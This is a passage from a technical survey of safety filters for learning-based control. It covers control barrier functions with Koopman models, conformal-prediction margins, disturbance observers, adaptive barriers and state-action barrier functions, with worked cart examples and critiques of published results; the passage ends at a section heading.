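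Kaypak and colleagues prove that the true system satisfies the condition on average if the action passes the check with a margin of at least L times the model's error. They assume a bound on this error rather than deriving one from data. They also bound the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps, but this bound depends on (1 − η)ᴷ times the initial h. With their η of 0.05 and the 1,000 steps of one of their tasks, that factor is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the bound is practically 100%. A condition that holds only on average lets h decay almost to zero, where a little noise is enough to push the system out of the safe set. The method still outperformed the baselines in simulations with a unicycle, a car and a point mass.

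*LBA-CBF* (2026) starts from a fixed collection of candidate models, such as one for each payload or road surface. At every step, it ranks the models by prediction error over the last W transitions, keeps the plausible ones and requires the barrier condition to hold for every model it keeps. After a sudden change in the dynamics, the old observations drop out of the ranking within W steps. The designer has to make sure the collection includes a model close to the true dynamics.

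### Lifting the state to make the dynamics linear

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the neural network with a linear model of a longer state. The idea comes from Koopman operator theory, which describes a nonlinear system by the linear evolution of functions of its state. Consider

x₁′ = 0.9x₁ and x₂′ = 0.8x₂ + x₁² + u.

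The squared term makes this system nonlinear. We can add a third variable, z₃ = x₁². Since z₃′ = (0.9x₁)² = 0.81z₃, the next value of each variable is now a weighted sum of the current variables and the action. The list of all three variables, z, is the lifted state.

Exact lifting with a short list is rare. If the action pushed x₁ instead, so that x₁′ = 0.9x₁ + u, the next value of z₃ would contain 1.8x₁u and u². The list would need further variables, and no fixed weight on u could represent the product x₁u. In practice, the designer chooses a finite list and accepts an error r:

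z′ = Az + Bu + r.

Kushwaha and Biron's list contains the original state and 32 radial basis functions, which are bumps centred on typical states in the data. They collect 10,000 transitions with random actions and choose the matrices A and B by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ‖z′ − Az − Bu‖² + λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The second term, with λ = 10⁻⁴, discourages large weights. Computing the solution takes one matrix inversion, and the matrix's size depends on the length of the list rather than the number of transitions.

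The barrier is linear in the lifted state: h = cᵀz + d. Since z includes the original variables, a position or speed limit already has this form. With a margin ρ, the barrier condition becomes

cᵀBu ≥ (1 − η)h(z) + ρ − cᵀAz − d,

which is linear in u, so the filter is again a quadratic program. The program lifts the measured state afresh at every step, so prediction errors do not build up over time.

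However, cᵀB is the same in every state, so each action has a fixed effect on h in the model. On a walking robot, an ankle torque pushes the body forward only while the foot is on the ground. A longer list z does not help, because B would still be constant.

### A margin from held-out errors

Kushwaha and Biron set ρ to the 95th percentile of |cᵀr| over 2,000 transitions held out from the fit. Multiplying by cᵀ keeps only the part of the error that changes h, so for a speed limit, errors in the predicted joint angles do not widen the margin.

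If |cᵀr| ≤ ρ at every step and the filter never needs slack, the true system satisfies the barrier condition. The true next value of h is the predicted value plus cᵀr, so it is at least (1 − η)h(z) + ρ − ρ = (1 − η)h(z).

For the cart that moves 0.1u per step towards a wall at 1 metre, the margin lowers the speed cap from 10η(1 − x) to 10(η(1 − x) − ρ). With η = 0.2 and ρ = 0.02, the cap reaches zero when the cart is 10 centimetres from the wall. In general, a system can hold h steady only if h is at least ρ/η. A margin therefore shrinks the usable part of the safe set by ρ/η, just as a slack of up to ε enlarges the invariant set by ε/η.

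### Results on six tasks

Kushwaha and Biron applied this filter to the actions chosen by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm, and tested it on six simulated tasks with three random seeds each. In the CartPole tasks, a cart that balances a pole must stay within 0.2 metres of the centre. A quadrotor must stay above a minimum altitude, and Walker and HalfCheetah must stay within a speed limit. The table compares the filtered agent with ordinary SAC.

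| Task | Margin ρ | Unsafe steps, SAC | Unsafe steps, filtered | Cost per episode, SAC | Cost per episode, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| CartPole, tracking | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 0% | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 31.4 | 32.3 |
| Walker | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% | 778 | 66 |
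| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% | 979 | 191 |

Kushwaha and Biron conclude from the percentages that the filter works when ρ is small, and that a designer can use ρ to predict before training whether the filter will succeed. They attribute the large margins on the walking robots to impacts with the ground, which a linear model predicts poorly. A Lagrangian version of SAC constrains only the expected cost, yet on Walker it was unsafe in only 3.3% of steps and had a slightly higher return than the filtered agent. On HalfCheetah, it was unsafe in 97.7% of steps.

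The quadrotor also needed a different barrier. Altitude has relative degree two, so thrust has almost no effect on it within one step. Kushwaha and Biron therefore use a weighted sum of height and vertical speed,

h = a₁(y − y_min) + a₂ẏ,

which is the high-order construction with other constants. It multiplied the effect of the action on h by 40, from 0.000055 to 0.0022 per unit. The cart's position limits have the same problem, but its barriers use position alone.

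### Costs that do not match the violation rates

The filtered agent's costs do not match its reported shares of unsafe steps. For SAC and the two other unfiltered learning agents, the cost is about 250 times the share of unsafe steps on the quadrotor and 1,000 times on Walker and HalfCheetah, as expected if each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost and episodes last 250 and 1,000 steps. By the same ratios, the filtered agent's cost corresponds to about 13% unsafe steps on the quadrotor's tracking task, where the reported share is 0.4%, and to 19% on HalfCheetah, where the reported share is 83%.

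The filter made little difference to the cost on CartPole and the quadrotor, where ρ is small, but reduced it by 92% on Walker and 80% on HalfCheetah, where ρ is large. This pattern is the opposite of the published conclusion. With three seeds, the costs are also noisy. On the tracking task, the standard deviation of the filtered quadrotor's cost was 31.8, almost as large as the mean.

The reported values of h do not fit either. On CartPole, the lowest h when balancing is 1.94, but a cart that must stay within 0.2 metres of the centre can never be more than 0.2 metres from the nearer limit. On HalfCheetah, the lowest h is −18.8, which in metres per second would mean exceeding the speed limit by about 68 kilometres per hour.

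The program may have computed h with a limit of about 2 metres, or from a rescaled position, which could explain the CartPole results. The filter would then hardly ever act, and the agent would behave like ordinary SAC. This would fit the equal costs, the nearly equal returns (88.6 and 88.5 when balancing) and the intervention rate of only 0.02% in the tracking task. Kushwaha and Biron say their code is public, so others can check this. Until someone does, the zero violations on CartPole are weak evidence for the filter.

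The slack penalty could explain the quadrotor's cost. The printed filter minimises half the squared change in the action plus 10,000 times the squared slack. If one unit of action changes h by b, this objective removes only the fraction

20,000b²/(1 + 20,000b²)

of any shortfall in the barrier condition and leaves the rest as slack, even if the motors could remove all of it. With the improved barrier, b = 0.0022 and the fraction is 9%. A linear penalty like that of Cheng and colleagues avoids this: if it is large enough, the slack is zero whenever an allowed action meets the condition.

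### Stricter settings on Walker

Kushwaha and Biron also varied the decay rate η on Walker, with one seed for each of the two new settings.

| Decay rate η | Return | Unsafe steps | h needed to hold steady (ρ/η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,607 | 37.0% | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 26 | 6.7% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3,405 | 84.5% | 1.4 |

With η = 0.7, the filter overrode the agent at 85% of steps, and the agent never learned to walk properly. Its violation rate was low because the robot hardly moved. With η = 0.5, the strictest setting, the condition was usually impossible to meet, so the filter used slack and left the agent almost unconstrained, which led to the most violations. At 150,000 steps, all three settings had still looked safe because the robot could not yet run fast enough to break the limit.

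At Walker's lowest reported h of −7.81, the condition is nearly impossible to meet. Its right-hand side, (1 − η)h + ρ, is 0.1 × (−7.81) + 0.698 = −0.083, so the next h must be at least −0.083, and the robot would have to lose almost all of its excess speed in one step. This agrees with the high slack rates Kushwaha and Biron report, but not with their claim that the failures occur partly because the condition becomes trivial once the robot is unsafe. They base that claim on the right-hand side being negative, but a negative bound is still hard to meet when h is far below it.

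### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee about the next error, which a 95th percentile from old data does not provide by itself. It requires only that the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. It does not assume a normal distribution or a bound on an RKHS norm.

Suppose there are 19 held-out errors. If the next error is exchangeable with them, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth in size. The chance that it is among the largest two is 10%, so with 90% probability it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the held-out errors. In general, for n held-out errors and a risk α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where

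k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is greater than n, no held-out error is large enough and the margin is infinite.

This guarantee covers one step and one barrier. An episode of 1,000 steps with two barriers has 2,000 chances to fail, so keeping the sum of their risks at 2% requires α = 0.02/2,000 = 0.00001. With 2,000 held-out errors, k is 2,001 and the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires about 100,000 held-out errors, and with that many it equals the largest of them.

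Kushwaha and Biron do this calculation themselves, but wrongly say that an infinite margin makes the barrier condition trivially satisfied. It makes the condition impossible to satisfy, because the predicted h would have to be infinite, so the filter would need slack at every step.

Calibrating on whole runs needs far fewer independent samples. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Hsu and Tsukamoto that records only the largest model error in each run. A single conformal bound then covers every step of the next run, and a risk of 2% requires only 49 calibration runs. Errors within a run may be strongly correlated, since only the runs have to be exchangeable. The drawback is that the margin must be large enough for the worst moment of nearly every run.

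### Why a changing policy breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability fails if the new data come from a different policy. A robot that takes random actions soon falls over and rarely runs fast. After training, it mostly runs at speeds that are rare in the held-out data, where the errors may be much larger. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that learning generally violates the exchangeability assumption, and recommend comparing new errors with ρ during training.

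The margin also changes the policy, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this change makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must stay at zero or above, the model is ẋ = u, and the true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u. The model has the wrong sign for the action's effect, as in the example of the pendulum with the reversed motor.

The original policy is u = −0.3, which raises x, so every run is safe. With a decay constant of 0.5, a risk of 10% and runs of two seconds, the correct margin for this policy's errors is 1.34. The filter therefore requires

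u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x.

It predicts that a positive action will raise x, but the action lowers x, and every run that starts between 0 and 1 leaves the safe set. The larger actions also push the model error above 1.34 in every run. The margin was valid for the old policy but not for the new policy that resulted from using it.

They repair this by changing the margin gradually. Let rⱼ be the current margin and qⱼ the conformal bound measured under it. Suppose that changing the margin by some amount changes a run's largest error by at most κ times that amount. The next margin then has to satisfy

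r ≥ qⱼ + κ|r − rⱼ|.

With rⱼ = 2.6, qⱼ = 2.0 and κ = 0.3, the smallest solution is 2.14. The 0.14 above qⱼ covers errors that the new policy might add. However, κ depends on Lipschitz constants of the unknown system, and its theoretical value grows exponentially with run length. The proof that the margins converge requires κ < 1/3.

The test used a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with a margin meant to cover the largest error in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once covered it in 66.8% of runs, one recalibrated after every round without the correction in 87.2%, and the corrected margin in 99.8%. All three kept every run safe, so the test shows that uncorrected margins can fall short of their stated coverage, but not that they cause collisions.

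### Weighted and adaptive margins

Weighting the held-out errors can restore the guarantee if the designer knows the true ratio of how often the new and old policies visit each state. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes this method, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. If the new policy visits a state ten times as often as the old one did, the error there counts ten times as much in the percentile. No weight can help with a state that the old policy never visited. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), these methods have seen limited practical use because quantities like these ratios are difficult to evaluate, especially with many variables.

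*Neural Barriers* uses a simpler rule that multiplies each error's weight by a fixed factor φ at every new measurement, so recent errors count more. This handles gradual change without ratios, but the fixed weights are only a guess at how the system is changing, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. Discounting old errors also limits how low the margin's risk can be. Even with unlimited data, the rule leaves a weight of 1 − φ on an infinite error, so with φ = 0.99 no finite margin can have a risk below 1%.

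The paper tests this margin with a high-order CBF and a neural network that learns the residual during the run. Each second, the controller computes 100 actions, updates the margin ten times and updates the network twice. In simulation, a robot tries to follow a circle that lies inside an obstacle, so the filter has to keep correcting the robot while an unknown force pulls it inward or pushes it outward.

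The method aimed to cover the model error 60% of the time, because a higher target made the robot too cautious at first. With online learning, actual coverage ranged from 57% to 67%, and the robot never entered an obstacle in ten trials of each setting. When the force kept changing direction, a tuned adaptive CBF from earlier work violated its constraint about 42% of the time. A worst-case margin was also safe, but it kept the robot an average of 1.59 metres from a single obstacle, compared with 0.36 metres for the new method.

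The robot was thus safe even though the error exceeded the margin about 40% of the time. The filter assumes the worst combination of errors within the margin, and real errors often point in a harmless direction. This helped in the simulation, but 60% coverage does not imply a probability of safety above 60%. The researchers raised the target coverage to 90% when they flew a 38-gram quadrotor in front of a row of fans.

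The paper also derives a margin that uses Lipschitz constants instead of estimating the true residual from differences between successive states. This margin is much wider. In the single-obstacle tests, it kept the robot an average of 1.1 to 2.6 metres from the obstacle, which removed much of the benefit of learning.

Adaptive conformal inference widens the margin after an error exceeds it and narrows it slightly after each error that does not. Over a long run, the share of errors that exceed the margin approaches the target, however the system changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list two papers by Zhou, Zhang and Luo that combine this method with CBFs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the method to a learned reachability function, adjusting the threshold at which a backup policy takes over.

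These guarantees apply to an average over time. With a target miss rate of 5%, a run of 1,000 steps may contain 50 misses, and all 50 may occur in a row as the robot approaches an obstacle. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues find that adaptive methods generally do not guarantee a probability of safety for the whole run.

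## Estimating only the error in the barrier condition

Given a nominal model, a safety filter needs only one more number for each barrier and action, the error b in the predicted rate of change of h:

ḣ = ḣ_nominal(x, u) + b,

where b is the product of ∇h and the error in the predicted ẋ.

In *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2022) simulate an automated truck that follows a car on a road of unknown slope. The barrier is h = D − 5 − 2v, where D is the distance in metres and v is the truck's speed. If a descent adds 1 metre per second squared to the truck's acceleration, h falls 2 metres per second faster than the model predicts, so b = −2. A crosswind that pushes the truck sideways makes the predicted state less accurate but does not change b.

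A Gaussian process can estimate b with a margin, and Kushwaha and Biron set their margin from held-out errors in the same direction. Other methods need neither a kernel nor held-out data, but they make their own assumptions.

### Learned corrections for a walking robot

Choi and colleagues train a neural network to correct the constraints of a controller for RABBIT, a simulated two-legged robot with 14 state variables and four motors. The barriers limit where the swinging foot may go, so they have relative degree two. The corrected constraint is

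ḧ_nominal(x, μ) + b₀(x) + b₁(x)μ + k₁h + k₂ḣ ≥ 0.

Here μ is the command left to choose after the controller cancels the nominal model's nonlinear terms, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. The network estimates b₀, the error in the drift, and b₁, the error in the action's effect.

The same network corrects two constraints on the forces between foot and ground and a stability constraint that makes the robot's deviation from its planned gait shrink over time. Each of the five constraints needs one number for b₀ and four for b₁, so the network has 25 outputs.

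The network learns by reinforcement learning, with the corrections as its actions. At each time step the reward is

−w₁(V̇ − V̇_est)² − Σ w₂(ḧ − ḧ_est)² − Σ w₃(ζ − ζ_est)² − (penalty for falling).

V measures the deviation from the gait, ζ stands for a contact-force constraint, the subscript marks the corrected estimates, and the weights w are positive. The program computes the true V̇ and ḧ by numerically differentiating the recorded motion, so it does not need the true f and g.

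In the main test, the robot's links had twice the mass and inertia that the nominal model assumed. Each step had to land on a stepping stone, within a 5-centimetre window whose near edge varied around 35 centimetres. Training took 133 episodes of ten steps each, or about 75 minutes on an ordinary processor. In the published run after training, the robot landed on all 20 stones and stayed within the friction limit. Without the corrections, the controller missed a stone after 5.6 steps on average.

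Choi and colleagues then reset the links to their nominal mass and put a weight on the robot's torso. The learned corrections still worked for weights between 43 and 72 kilograms on the 32-kilogram robot. The lower limit suggests that corrections learned for a heavy robot do not work on a lightly loaded one.

Training also depends on how long the uncorrected controller keeps the robot upright. When the true masses were 0.7 times the nominal ones, that controller failed after one step and training still succeeded. At 0.5 times the nominal masses, the controller failed after 0.06 seconds and training failed too. The robot has to fall to incur the penalty, so the method suits a simulator better than a physical machine.

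The paper does not bound the error in b₀ and b₁, and the filter has no margin for it. The reward measures only the sum b₀ + b₁μ, so if μ barely varies in some state, many pairs (b₀, b₁) fit equally well. Adding random noise to μ during training reduces this problem. The corrections also influence where the robot goes, so the agent can earn more reward by steering towards states where its estimates are accurate. Supervised regression on the same transitions would avoid that incentive, and Choi and colleagues leave open which approach is better. They assume that the nominal stability function also works for the true robot, and they do not guarantee that the program always has a solution.

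### How a disturbance observer works

A disturbance observer estimates the present model error from the motion of the last few milliseconds. Control engineers used observers long before CBFs. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, put one behind a reinforcement learning agent. They assume

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x),

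with known f and g and an unknown disturbance d. The observer runs a prediction x̂ alongside the real system:

dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d̂ − a(x̂ − x).

The constant a is positive, and d̂ is the current estimate of the disturbance. Every T seconds, the observer replaces it by

d̂ = −(x̂ − x) · a/(e^(aT) − 1).

For small T, the last factor is close to 1/T, so the first estimate is roughly the unexpected part of the motion divided by the time it took.

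Zhao, Mao and colleagues (2020) derive the error bound in *Adaptive Robust Quadratic Programs using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*. For a single state variable, the argument is as follows.

1. Let z = x̂ − x. Subtracting the true dynamics from the prediction gives dz/dt = −az + d̂ − d.
2. Over one interval, z therefore changes to e^(−aT)z + (d̂ − d̄)(1 − e^(−aT))/a, where d̄ is a weighted average of d over that interval.
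3. The update rule makes the term with d̂ equal to −e^(−aT)z, which cancels the old error. What remains is −d̄(1 − e^(−aT))/a.
4. Applying the update rule again gives the next estimate, d̂ = e^(−aT)d̄.

The estimate is thus a slightly reduced average of the disturbance over the previous interval. If d is continuous, it equalled d̄ at some moment in that interval, at most 2T before the observer replaces the estimate. Suppose that d never exceeds M in size and changes by at most R per second. Then

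|d − d̂| ≤ E = 2RT + (1 − e^(−aT))M.

With n state variables, the bound is √n times as large. During the first interval the observer has no estimate, and the error can be as large as M. The filter uses E as its margin:

L_f h + L_g h u + ∇h·d̂ − ‖∇h‖E ≥ −α(h).

### A cart in the wind

Take a cart whose action u is its velocity, with a wall at x = 1 and h = 1 − x. Wind adds an unknown velocity d of at most 1 metre per second, which changes by at most 2 metres per second each second. With a = 1 and T = 0.01 seconds, the margin is

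E = 2 × 2 × 0.01 + 0.00995 × 1 = 0.05.

Suppose the true d is a steady 0.3 and the cart's first command is 0.1. In the first hundredth of a second, the model predicts a movement of 1 millimetre, but the cart moves 4 millimetres. The observer's estimate is then 0.297.

When the cart is 20 centimetres from the wall, the barrier condition with α(h) = 2h limits its approach speed to 0.4 metres per second, including the wind's contribution.

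| What the filter uses | Highest command it accepts |
|---|---|
| The true disturbance | 0.10 |
| The observer and its margin | 0.05 |
| Only the limit of 1 on the wind | −0.60 |
| The nominal model without a margin | 0.40 |

The worst-case filter makes the cart reverse, while the filter without a margin lets it approach at 0.7 metres per second. With the observer, the allowed approach speed is only 0.05 metres per second lower than with perfect knowledge.

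### Comparison with a Gaussian process

Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan tested their filter against the Gaussian process filter that Cheng, Orosz and colleagues introduced in 2019. In one task, a wheeled robot, modelled as a unicycle, drives around obstacles on slippery ground. In the other, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane follows a path inside a circle of radius 0.85 metres. The table gives violation rates during training, over all 200 episodes for the wheeled robot and the first 2,000 for the quadrotor.

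| Task and filter | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, observer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wheeled robot, Gaussian process | 12.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, observer | 15.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, Gaussian process | 91.4% | 79.6% | 59.8% | 40.4% |
| Quadrotor, Gaussian process, pretrained policy | 30.8% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 7.8% |

The observer also sped up learning. The wheeled robot's policy converged within 60 episodes with the observer, but took at least 90 with the Gaussian process. The quadrotor's policy converged in under 2,000 episodes with the observer, while most trials with the Gaussian process had not found an equally good policy after 6,000. The Gaussian process also took about three or more times as much computing time.

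The comparison favours the observer in one respect, because its designer supplies limits on the disturbance before training, whereas the Gaussian process used a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, which Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan themselves criticise as too small when data are scarce. A Gaussian process with a uniform bound might have had fewer violations, but its filter would have been more cautious.

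In theory, the observer's filter should never have failed. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan explain the quadrotor's 15.8% by saying that their h may not be a valid barrier under the disturbance and the limits on thrust. But h = ½(r² − p²), where r is the circle's radius and p is the quadrotor's distance from the centre, has a defect even without those limits. When the quadrotor hovers level at the side of the circle, its thrust points straight up and has no effect on ḧ. It has to tilt before it can push itself back, so even a perfect estimate of the disturbance would not fix the defect.

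### What the error bound assumes

The nominal f need not be accurate, because the observer counts any error in f as part of d. But the designer must still know M and R. If d depends on the state, R is the product of the state's top speed and a Lipschitz constant for d, and data cannot give an upper bound on that constant. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan find the resulting margin too wide in most cases and suggest tightening it through simulations with plausible disturbances, but no proof shows that a margin chosen this way is wide enough.

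The disturbance must change slowly compared with T. Zhao and colleagues simulate cruise control on a road whose disturbance oscillates ten times a second and peaks at 1.96 metres per second squared. Their stated error bound is 2.98 for updates every 10 milliseconds, which is worse than assuming no road disturbance, and 0.298 for updates every millisecond. The printed constants give a bound of at least 0.49 for the faster updates, although the error from this disturbance cannot exceed about 0.25. With those updates, the car stayed safe and drove almost as well as one whose controller knew the disturbance. A worst-case margin also kept the car safe, but slowed it more than necessary. The bound does not cover sudden jumps, such as a foot hitting the ground or a tyre reaching ice, because they have no finite R.

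The proof assumes exact measurements, but measurement noise limits how small T can be. Suppose the cart's position sensor is wrong by up to a millimetre. Two successive errors in opposite directions can shift the estimate by about 2 millimetres per hundredth of a second, or 0.2 metres per second, which is four times the margin. Updating every millisecond would reduce the margin to 0.005 but raise the error caused by noise to 2 metres per second.

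Delays impose a similar limit on how fast an observer can correct its estimate. Alan and colleagues' observer estimates b directly and moves its estimate b̂ towards the true value at the rate k(b − b̂). Once the initial error has died out, the remaining error is at most the fastest rate of change of b divided by k. For the truck, this bound is 1.08/0.55 = 1.96 metres per second. With that bound as the margin and α(h) = 0.25h, the truck can hold h steady only at 1.96/0.25 = 7.8 metres or more. A larger k would reduce the margin, but because the engine and brakes have a delay of 0.8 seconds, too large a k makes the truck's speed unstable.

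An error in g is harder to handle, because the disturbance then depends on the action. Suppose there is no wind, but the cart moves at 1.5u where the model predicts u. While u = 0.1, the observer correctly estimates a disturbance of 0.05. If the agent then requests full speed 1 metre from the wall, the filter allows u = 2 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 1.9. The cart moves at 2.85, although the barrier condition allows only 2.

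The observer corrects this after one interval, but the correction overshoots. If the true effect is G times the modelled one and the agent keeps demanding full speed, each new command is

u_next = 2h − E − (G − 1)u.

For G = 1.5, the overshoot halves at every update and the commands settle. If G is above 2, the swings grow at every update until the motor reaches its limit, and if G is negative, the commands grow until they reach the same limit. Alan and colleagues leave the case of an uncertain g to future work.

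### Adding a learned residual

An observer stores only its current estimate of the disturbance, not how the disturbance depends on the state. If a car crosses the same patch of ice on every lap, the observer detects the ice again each time, always slightly late. A planner or backup controller also cannot use the observer to predict the disturbance two seconds ahead, or in a state that the car has never visited. A learned residual can make such predictions, though they may be wrong far from the data.

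*Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2024) combines the two. A neural network learns the residuals in both f and g during the run, and the observer estimates only the remaining error. For the cart, a network that reduced both M and R by 80% would shrink the margin from 0.05 to 0.01. Because the network also learns the error in g, the observer no longer has to follow every change of action.

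They tested the combination on a small physical racing car that drove back and forth across an arena 4.2 metres wide with a hazard in the middle. Each method trained for ten minutes on the real car, starting from a policy that had learned in a simulator to avoid the walls but not the hazard.

| Filter | Time per trip | Unsafe time steps per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.42 s | 146.1 |
| Learned residual | 3.42 s | 7.33 |
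| Observer | 3.47 s | 2.60 |
| Both | 3.37 s | 2.07 |

Most of the improvement over the learned residual comes from the observer. The last step, from 2.60 to 2.07, is small, and the paper doesn't report the spread of these numbers. The combination also earned the highest reward in simulated Safety Gym tasks, with 50% model errors and wind that constantly changed direction.

Kalaria and colleagues describe the filtered actions as provably safe, but the constraint printed in their paper uses d̂ with no margin for its error. A proof would also need bounds on the part of the disturbance that the network does not model, which changes whenever the network's weights change.

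### Adaptive barriers for unknown constants

Sometimes the designer knows the form of the error and lacks only a few constants, such as a drag coefficient. The dynamics are then

ẋ = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u,

with known f, F and g and an unknown constant vector θ. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, introduced the adaptive CBF for this case. In its simplest form, the filter uses a running estimate θ̂ and requires ∇h·(f + Fθ̂ + gu) ≥ 0, while the estimate changes at the rate −Γ(∇h F)ᵀ. The gain matrix Γ sets the speed of adaptation.

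The proof combines h with the estimation error:

H = h − ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀΓ⁻¹(θ − θ̂).

When one differentiates H, the unknown error appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. H therefore never decreases, and if it starts at zero or above, h stays there too. This gives the condition for the guarantee:

smallest eigenvalue of Γ ≥ c²/(2h(x₀)),

where c bounds the initial error in θ̂. For a cart in a steady wind known to within 0.5 metres per second, the gain must be at least 0.25 if the cart starts 50 centimetres from the wall, and 2.5 if it starts at 5 centimetres.

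The estimate need not approach the true value. For this cart, ∇h F is −1 everywhere, so the estimated wind towards the wall rises forever at the rate Γ, whatever the real wind does. The filter therefore drives the cart backwards ever faster. Allowing h to fall at the usual rate α(h) does not solve the problem, because Taylor and Ames construct an example in which the system then always ends up in an oscillation that leaves the safe set. They flatten h away from the boundary, so that adaptation happens only near it. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, show that this flattening can make the controller switch rapidly between two actions.

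Their own condition lets the system approach the edge of a slightly smaller set:

∇h·(f + Fθ̂ + gu) ≥ −α(h − ½ϑᵀΓ⁻¹ϑ),

where ϑ is the largest possible estimation error. If the cart's error is at most 0.5 and the gain is 2.5, the set shrinks by 5 centimetres. Faster adaptation shrinks it less, but high gains cause problems of their own in practice. Lopez and colleagues therefore also use the recorded motion to rule out values of θ that contradict it, which reduces ϑ and lets the set grow back.

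Later designs relax other restrictions. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez and Slotine, 2022) adjusts the gain during the run and covers constants whose effects the action cannot cancel directly. For constants whose effects the action can cancel, *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) proves safety with almost no loss of usable space. Kamaldar adds a term that reduces the prediction error, and proves safety even if the motion never varies enough to identify θ and the measured ẋ has a bounded error. The action's effect must still be known exactly.

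*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) allows unknown constants in g as well. The margin then depends on the action the filter is solving for. If the cart's response to a unit command may be wrong by 0.2, a command of 1 needs a margin of 0.2 and a command of 0.1 needs only 0.02. The condition holds for every response in this range if it holds at both ends, which gives two linear constraints. With several unknown constants, a duality argument also gives linear constraints, so the filter remains a quadratic program.

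*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the backup method, which has to predict the system's escape several seconds ahead. Estimated constants can supply that prediction, which an observer could not, because F and its counterpart for the action are known at every state. The prediction error grows with time. If the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1 per second, a constant error of 0.1 in ẋ can put the predicted state off by 0.64 after two seconds. The method also requires a separate error bound for each constant. The bounds from one suitable estimator shrink only while the motion makes the constants' effects distinguishable. When a truck holds a steady speed on an even slope, for example, the estimator cannot separate drag from rolling resistance, so the bounds do not shrink.

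## Filters that need no dynamics model at run time

Gaussian processes, neural networks and disturbance observers help a filter predict how an action will change h. A filter that uses the state-action CBF of He and colleagues does not need this prediction at run time. Training builds the effects of the dynamics into the CBF's values, as it does for an action-value function, but the CBF's values measure safety instead of reward.

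### A barrier function of the state and the action

A state-action CBF is a function Q(x, u) with a set S of states that together meet three conditions:

1. S is not empty, and h(x) ≥ 0 for every state in S.
2. In every state in S, at least one allowed action has Q(x, u) ≥ 0.
3. From a state in S, every allowed action with Q(x, u) ≥ 0 leads to another state in S.

Here h only has to mark the permitted states and need not be a CBF. The filter executes the action closest to the proposed one among those with Q(x, u) ≥ 0. From any state in S, at least one such action exists, and every such action leads to a state in S, so a system that starts in S never leaves it.

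The dynamics enter only through condition 3, which is used during training. At run time the filter just evaluates Q for candidate actions. But Q is usually a neural network that is nonlinear in u, so the filter has to solve a nonlinear program instead of a quadratic one.

### A Bellman equation for safety

The reachability value V(x) is the lowest h that the system will ever reach from x under the best sequence of actions. Suppose that the first action is u and all later ones are the best available. The lowest h is then either the present one or the lowest from the next state onwards:

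Q(x, u) = min{h(x), V(x′)}.

Choosing the best action at x′ gives V(x′) = max over u′ of Q(x′, u′), and therefore

Q(x, u) = min{h(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′)}.

This resembles the ordinary Bellman equation, with a minimum in place of the sum of rewards. It contains the next state but no formula for it, so a recorded transition is enough to evaluate the right-hand side.

Suppose a cart is d cells from a wall and moves at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step the cart advances by its speed, and then the action changes the speed by −1, 0 or 1. Let h = d, which is negative inside the wall. A natural first guess for Q is min{h(x), h(x′)}. The following calculation applies this guess to a cart that is 3 cells away and accelerates from speed 1.

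- The next state is 2 cells from the wall, so the first guess is 2.
- The first update looks one step further. At speed 2 the cart arrives at d = 0 whatever it does, and the value falls to 0.
- The second update looks another step ahead. Even if the cart brakes, it arrives at the wall with speed 1 and ends up one cell inside, so the value falls to −1.
- Further updates change nothing, because the cart can then stop.

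The final values for a cart 3 cells from the wall are:

| Speed | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | – |

A test on the next value of h alone would allow the cart to accelerate from speed 1, since it would still be 2 cells from the wall, but the filter rejects this action because its Q is negative.

### Why errors do not die out

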